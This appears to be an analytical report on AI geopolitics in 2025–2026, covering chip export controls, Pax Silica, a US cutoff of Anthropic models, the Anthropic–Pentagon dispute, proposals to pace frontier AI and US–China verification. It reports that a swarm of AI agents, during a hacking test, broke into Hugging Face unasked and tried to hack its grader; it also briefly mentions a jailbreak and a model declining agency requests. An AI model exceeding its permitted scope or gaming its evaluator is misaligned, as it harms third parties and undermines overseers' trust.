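| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits | Withheld ASML's best machines from China from 2019, and required licences for some older ones from September 2023 | Refused to copy the American rules wholesale |
| Japan | Chipmaking tools and most of the light-sensitive coatings used in printing circuits | Required licences for 23 kinds of equipment from July 2023 | Avoided naming China as the target |
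| Taiwan | TSMC's factories, which make roughly nine-tenths of the most advanced chips | TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, and the government blacklisted Huawei in 2025 | Rejected an American proposal in 2025 to split chip production evenly |
| South Korea | Most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need | Mainly through American rules that bind its companies | Lobbied to keep its companies' factories in China supplied |

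### Persuasion and pressure

Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment in January 2023 after months of American lobbying, and neither published the terms. They knew that Washington might regulate their companies anyway if they refused. Under its foreign direct product rule, Washington claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, which include nearly every advanced chip. In May 2020 the Commerce Department used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, which then provided about a seventh of TSMC's revenue. When it extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

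Joining the coalition costs allied countries money. Chinese customers accounted for about 36% of ASML's sales in 2024. Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory makers, own large factories in China that need American-licensed equipment. The US government gave them open-ended permission in 2023, withdrew it in 2025, and then offered one-year licences.

Beijing can also retaliate. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers ran short of simple chips, and within two months the Dutch suspended the order that gave them control. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues that Europe bargains weakly despite being home to ASML, because it has no common semiconductor policy.

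CoCom's members all feared the Soviet army. Today Japan and Taiwan are China's neighbours, but the Netherlands is far from China and has had its own reasons to worry about the United States. In January 2026 President Trump briefly threatened tariffs on the Netherlands and seven other European countries that opposed his bid for Greenland.

The controls could still work if some allies defected. A Chinese chip factory needs every important input, so one supplier's refusal to sell can hold it back even if the others sell freely. ASML's best machine is probably the hardest input for China to replace, which makes the Netherlands the most important member of the coalition. American chip production is more fragile, since a blockade of Taiwan would stop most of it even if the other allies stayed loyal.

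### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that aims to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. According to BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, the Netherlands, home to ASML, attended the launch without signing, and Taiwan, home to TSMC, only observed, as did the European Union and Canada.

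The declaration gained signatories quickly. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026, India in February, and the European Union and several European governments in June. By August it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on widening access to AI.

Amodei's June 2026 essay proposed a coalition with a much broader remit than Pax Silica. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend each other against hostile AI, adopt compatible safety rules, speed up approval of one another's new medicines, and reject AI-powered repression at home. Pax Silica covers part of the policy on chips and equipment. An American official said at its launch that it was "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY, whereas Amodei wants the disadvantages of staying outside to be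 clear.

The administration also has a programme to export the "full AI technology stack". Its only condition is that countries buy American technology and, like Xi's offers, it does not require them to promote democracy.

### What remains of the word "democracies"?

Pax Silica admitted two Gulf monarchies before it admitted India or the European Union. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, describes its purpose as shared economic security through shared supply chains (quoted in Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026). The UAE suits that purpose because it has cheap energy and plenty of capital. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department approved sales of Nvidia's best chips to state-backed companies in the UAE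 and Saudi Arabia, up to 35,000 for each company.

There is a reasonable case for these deals. G42, the Emirati company that received one of the approvals, had earlier removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments under American pressure, so the offer of American technology drew it away from China. But the offer didn't make the UAE more democratic. In 2019 Reuters reported that the Emirati government had employed former American intelligence officers to hack the phones of dissidents and journalists. Better AI would make this kind of surveillance easier.

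Amodei's plan allows for members that are not democracies. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries "prepared to meet the coalition's standards", including the ban on AI-powered repression. That condition would matter if the coalition enforced it. Past alliances give little reason to expect that it would, since NATO's founders included Portugal under a dictator and the original Entente grew to include the tsar's Russia.

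Anthropic has also made compromises. In a 2025 memo that Wired published, Amodei told employees that the company would seek investment from the Gulf, though he was not thrilled that this would probably enrich dictators. He distinguished taking their money from building powerful AI on their territory, where they might seize it. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined an Anthropic funding round that September.

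### The June 2026 cutoff

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and its more heavily safeguarded version, Fable 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic saw no way to comply except by switching both models off for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

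Officials had apparently learned of a jailbreak for Fable. Anthropic said it had seen evidence only of a narrow one, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It also said other public models could find the same flaws. This account comes only from Anthropic, which had a product to defend.

The entente strategy is meant to separate the coalition from its adversaries, but the order treated British and Chinese users alike. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump administration, found this hard to reconcile with the administration's willingness to sell advanced chips to China.

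The government soon backed down. In late June it let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again (Axios, 2026, *Trump puts allies on notice*).

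Allied politicians drew much the same lesson. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be doing something wrong if it did not "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The Edge Singapore reports that he had earlier proposed that "middle powers" such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea share computing resources. It also quotes Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, who thought the ban showed that Washington saw Europe as an enemy.

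Suppose a foreign hospital would get 10 units of value a year from the best American model, or nothing if Washington cut off its access, and 7 from a weaker open model that it runs itself. The weaker model is the better choice once the chance of a cutoff exceeds 30%. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and nobody can switch off a copy that a hospital has already downloaded. Unreliable access to American models therefore helps Chinese laboratories even if their models stay months behind.

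So far, though, allies have complained but mostly stayed. The European Union joined Pax Silica while the ban was still in force, and afterwards sought more access to Mythos. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could, and build alternatives where they couldn't. Cohere would gain from this because it sells an alternative to American models, but his description fits what governments have done.

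Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts about 135 publicly funded projects in 46 countries to build national AI capacity. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks led European governments to look for alternatives to American technology, and he saw the same reaction beginning. Most of the projects probably began before June, so the embargo probably did not cause them, though it may help them get funding. Few are likely to reach the frontier. If several did, the coalition would have more competing developers to slow down.

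### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The strategy also assumes that whoever gains the lead will use it well. In early 2026 the American government and Anthropic, a safety-minded laboratory, disagreed over what using it well means. Anthropic's contracts with the military banned the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contracts to allow any lawful use. He gave Amodei until 27 February to agree, and Amodei refused the day before, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

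Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, using an authority that Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) described as "normally reserved for foreign adversaries". The label barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Within about a day of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted the "lawful" wording and said it had kept similar limits. One company's refusal does little to constrain the government when a competitor is ready to take the contract.

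The government had a serious argument, since voters choose the people who command the armed forces and did not elect Amodei. The Pentagon also feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it could point to cases in which Claude had declined to answer an agency's researchers, and to Anthropic's view that one possible operation would break its terms of use.

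But a contract that allowed any lawful use could let the government watch Americans on a scale that Congress never considered. Amodei notes that American agencies can legally buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. Before AI, nobody had time to read it all. The Pentagon's position would be much easier to accept if Congress had updated the law first. And if the Pentagon only wanted a more reliable supplier, it could have cancelled the contract without penalising the company's other customers.

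In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under one law was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, under a different law, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers manipulation by "any person", which the majority held did not require bad intent. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

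### Limits on the holder of a lead

A large lead makes abuse more dangerous because it removes outside checks. When several countries have comparable AI, rivals and allies can resist a government that misuses its own. If only one coalition has powerful AI, and two or three American companies build all of it, the main restraints are American law and the ethics of the people who run those companies. The allies could threaten to withhold lithography machines or memory chips, but carrying out the threat would wreck some of their own most valuable companies.

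Amodei takes this danger seriously, particularly the risk of automated armies that would never refuse an unlawful order. In June 2026 he proposed that courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons alongside commanders, perhaps with a legal panel or judges holding an off switch. He would ban the weapons' domestic use and stop the government from buying data to get around privacy law. He would also give anyone facing legal or regulatory action access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

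He wants companies to have more separation of powers than private firms usually have. One example he gives is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

These are sensible limits, but most of them need new laws. Amodei wants every member of the coalition to have similar safeguards, and he was still asking Congress for them in June, so by his own standard the United States would not yet qualify. A government that debated the limits only after gaining its lead would have less reason to accept them.

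### Can flawed democracies correct themselves?

Advocates can reply that the entente strategy requires only that democracies can correct their mistakes. In 2026 the American government reversed the June cutoff in under three weeks, after public criticism from allies and experts. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, won one case, and kept selling its models to other customers. A Chinese company that publicly refused the People's Liberation Army could hardly expect the same. This reply is very strong as a comparison between the two governments.

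It is a weaker reason to trust whoever holds a decisive lead. In March, a California judge temporarily blocked one designation within weeks, but the dispute was still in court more than eight months after it began. That is longer than most estimates of America's lead over China, and powerful AI could change a lot in that time. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full appeals court will probably rehear the case, so the courts may yet correct the result. But that only works if officials obey judges and leave office when they lose elections. A leader with an obedient automated army would have less need to do either, so the safeguards have to be in place before the lead becomes decisive.

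The means of correction also belong mainly to Americans. Canadians whose hospital loses access to a model can't vote in American elections. They would have to rely on their own government to bargain for access, and Canada lacks the leverage that comes from making lithography machines.

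## Can democracies keep a lead and still agree limits with China?

New laws to restrain whoever holds a lead can take years to pass, and by September 2026 Amodei thought AI was moving too fast to wait for them. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. In 2024 he had expected that effect to be modest.

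His other reason was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

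He calls his remedy pacing. Companies would keep training models but improve them slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

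Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second step needs government help because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. For the third step, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, which he thought unlikely.

In November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a sarcastic account of the essay, reports that he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic set its own wait at 14 days. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though Google had released four new frontier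 models since mid-October.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 12 weeks, and waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the older model during each wait.

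### How far could democracies slow down alone?

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down without China only as far as their lead allows. Beyond that, he writes in a passage that Qian quotes, "CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, and supports chip controls and measures against model theft and distillation.

This ceiling looks low by his own estimates. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but also says that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even a one-year delay would use up the whole lead.

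That calculation assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep their pace while American ones slowed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. The laboratories distil American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 without this help.

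Based on ChinaTalk's figures, if American progress stopped completely, Chinese laboratories would catch up in about 7 months at their present speed, or about 13 months if their own compute limited their pace.

Cutting compute might also slow American companies less than it seems. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and that this advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so giving up half their compute would set American companies back about three months. The loss may be larger once AI systems do much of the research, because giving up chips would then also mean running fewer AI researchers.

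Widening the lead also conflicts with relying on China to slow down when America does. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers harvest from its models by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, the American lead should grow. But a Chinese laboratory that no longer depends on American models has less reason to slow down when those models stop improving.

ChinaTalk's other option is for American companies to keep new models private for longer while they test them. Chinese laboratories would then have to wait longer to copy them, so the American lead might hold or even grow. But the companies could still use their private models to build the next ones, and the July attack happened during a test, so a later release would not have prevented it.

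Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in 2025 that America's compute advantage was worth a year or two, and that ordinary safety rules would cause too little delay to matter. The limited lead is a problem mainly for the long slowdown that Amodei would like.

The obstacle to agreeing limits may be more political than technical. Qian argues that American anxiety about China is largely psychological, and that anxious people can always find some field, such as electricity or robots, in which China seems to be winning. If she is right, a wider lead might never make Washington comfortable with slowing down.

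### How did Washington and the other laboratories respond?

Four days before Amodei's September essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at a public event, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, points out that his objection to a pause depends on what China does, so Chinese cooperation might remove it. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) notes that Amodei was not asking for a pause and that he agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

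President Trump was more hostile. Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reports that he called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he said "whoever wins AI wins". If Trump means what he said, he was describing a winner-take-all race, which, in the game model by Roussel and colleagues, leaves the least room for an agreement.

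The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei within two days. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither man endorsed the full plan. None of the three named a rate of progress he would accept, so their support committed them to little. The New Indian Express reports that calls to Trump in August from the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's own company had stopped a proposal for the industry to regulate itself.

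David Sacks replied that the two leading companies need nobody's permission to slow down, and that the threat of lawsuits already makes them careful. The first point is fair, at least for a company acting alone. The second is weaker, because courts award damages after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

The government has been stricter in practice than Trump's language suggests. The Center for American Progress describes a secret system, introduced over a few months in 2026, that amounts to licensing frontier models. Washington has therefore accepted some limits at home while resisting an agreement on limits with Beijing.

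### What have the United States and China agreed?

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, and the two governments started a dialogue on AI. Around the beginning of September, China's state broadcaster published a post that many observers took as Beijing's terms for the next round. It said the talks should separate genuine security threats from technological competition. It also said the United States should first prove that its rules bind its own companies, and it singled out Anthropic.

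After Xi visited Washington in late September, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House added that a dialogue would meet by November and that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The two accounts match on the substance, but China's statement, according to The Express Tribune, called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", a name that does not use Trump's term.

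Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. A government also can't pass on a warning it doesn't have, and OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack shows that the company took about a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

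Six days after Bessent's speech, the Commerce Department announced its chip rule on rented computing power. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Bessent announced the main result on American television the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes it in three ways: people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

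These are very different promises. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, while the third might require only that a general approve an invasion, after which drones could act without further approval. Bessent also had an interest in presenting the trip as a success. The idea had a precedent in November 2024, when President Biden and Xi said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

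The incident channel and the understanding on military AI are political commitments, and in the American accounts of them, neither comes with inspections or a penalty for breaking it. A company that breaks the chip rule, by contrast, can face penalties under American law.

Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The issues left for that meeting were mainly about tariffs.

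### Did the lead help or hinder?

Anthropic predicted in May that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help the United States engage Chinese experts on safety. Critics such as Tegmark predicted that seeking a lead would push China to race instead. The events of 2026 fit neither prediction very well.

Bessent says the two presidents reached an understanding at the Shenzhen meeting, three days after Washington announced the chip rule. This is evidence against the strongest form of the critics' view, that any bid for a lead rules out cooperation. The evidence is weak because, as far as anyone knows, the understanding did not require either army to give up a weapon or either country to slow its AI.

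Anthropic's prediction has not been properly tested, because the lead was only about four to eight months. The two countries agreed on an incident channel without a large lead, but it is still unknown whether Beijing would make a significant concession if the lead were large.

Other causes may matter more than the lead. The Hugging Face attack gave both governments a vivid example of AI out of control, and both wanted calmer trade relations. The Center for American Progress suggests that Chinese leaders fear a careless American lab more than one of their own. If so, American capability brought them into talks partly by frightening them, which differs from the attraction Anthropic had in mind.

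Trump's reluctance fits the concern that a country with a lead has less reason to accept limits. In the public record for 2026, the United States resisted a slowdown at least as much as China did, though Beijing did not offer one either.

Agreements this modest cannot show which theory is right, because both allow for them. Suppose someone considers the two theories equally likely, and thinks a modest agreement had an 80% chance of happening if leads promote cooperation and a 60% chance if seeking them prevents it. Seeing the agreement should raise their confidence that leads promote cooperation only from 50% to 57%. A limit that required China to give up something it valued, signed while the lead was growing, would be much more informative. So would China refusing such a limit and then accepting it once Washington relaxed its chip controls.

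### National standards, a conditional treaty or a slowdown

The national safety standards that Tegmark proposed in *The Hopium Wars* need the least trust at the start, because each country would adopt them in its own interest. He expects countries to harmonise their standards later, as they did for drugs and aircraft, where regulators exchanged information and common rules made exporting easier.

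The comparison fails in one important respect. A country that approves a bad drug mostly harms its own patients, but an AI system that escapes control in one country could harm everyone, so others could not safely wait for countries to harmonise their rules. One reader of Tegmark's essay objected that the winning move is agreement, which is different from refusing to play.

The quantitative guarantees Tegmark wants for AGI would also be hard to give. Engineers can estimate how often a jet engine will fail because they have seen many engines run and fail. Nobody has comparable data for a system more capable than the people testing it, so the standard might block AGI for decades. Tegmark would accept that delay, but a government that expected its rival to cheat probably would not.

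In 2024 Otto Barten, who founded the Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a conditional AI treaty. Countries including the United States and China would promise to halt unsafe training once evaluators found that AI was close to escaping human control. Until then they could keep developing AI, so the treaty would require little of them now. It also fits Beijing's wish to separate real threats from competition.

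It is weakest at the point when someone warns of danger. A halt would leave the leader in front, so the follower would have a reason to deny the danger, and the leader might have commercial reasons to deny it too. If AI were improving itself quickly, the warning could also come too late for governments to act.

The third option is a gradual mutual slowdown. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a short forum post, suggests ceilings, timetables and phased reductions like those used in arms control. Small steps limit the harm from cheating. If each doubling of compute is worth about three months of progress, a 10% cut sets a country back about two weeks, so it would have lost very little if it discovered cheating after the first cut. Ten such cuts in a row would set it back about five months.

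The two governments would still have to decide what counts as equal. If both cut their compute by the same percentage, the United States keeps its full advantage and China formally accepts second place, which the Soviet Union refused to do in 1964. A common ceiling would erase that advantage. Amodei wants both the lead and an agreement, so he would need China to accept something close to proportional cuts. Beijing might do so if it feared a catastrophe enough or received something valuable in return, such as access to chips, which Amodei wants to keep restricting through export controls.

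The New Indian Express, drawing on the model by Roussel and colleagues, argues that a follower stops exploiting the leader's caution when it comes to see catastrophe as worse, and that a chip shortage does not change that view. This is a reason to share evidence of danger. The Center for American Progress proposes a technical briefing for Chinese officials on the Hugging Face attack, and wants both countries to publish their research on controlling AI. The United States could take either step on its own without giving up much of its lead.

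### What would inspectors have to see?

A verified slowdown requires each government to know how many chips the other has, where they are and what they are doing.

| What inspectors must establish | What they can use now | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| The number of advanced chips | Sales records and estimates of factory output | Smuggled chips and undeclared production |
| The location of data centres | Satellite images and electricity use | Small or scattered sites |
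| The work that the chips are doing | Company records and evaluators on site | Training disguised as ordinary service to customers |
| The rate of self-improvement | Companies' own measurements | Possibly almost everything, since nobody has agreed on a measure |

A campus that draws a gigawatt of power is hard to hide, but the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 would need only about 3 megawatts, roughly as much as a large hospital. Training today's best models takes far more power than that, so inspectors could probably detect preparations for the biggest runs. However, a fixed compute threshold would not stay useful for long. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei has estimated, then after two years a developer would need only a sixteenth of the compute to reach the same level.

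Inspectors could check declared training runs without watching every chip. Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed in 2023 that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector would repeat the calculation for a random sample of intervals to see whether each one produced the next copy. If a developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, checking 60 of them would give about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The method does not cover chips that the developer never declared, and somebody would have to build equipment that lets inspectors repeat the calculations without exposing the model to theft.

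A speed limit on self-improvement is much harder to verify. Satellites cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing, and counting training runs would not help much, because a finished model can do research without further training. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Amodei compares his speed limit to Cold War arms control talks, but those covered missiles, which satellites could count. On that precedent, a first agreement would do better to limit large data centres rather than the rate of progress.

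Amodei's embedded evaluators could close part of this gap, since someone inside a company can see what its models are working on. But their independence is already in dispute. The companies invite them in and keep a limited right to redact their findings, and Sacks says that METR, the best-known evaluator, shares staff and investors with Anthropic.

An agreement with China would be harder to verify, because Beijing would have little reason to trust evaluators whom American companies had chosen, and Washington would not trust Chinese ones. A Chinese evaluator with an employee's access to Anthropic could also see many of the secrets that Amodei's measures against theft and distillation are meant to keep from China.
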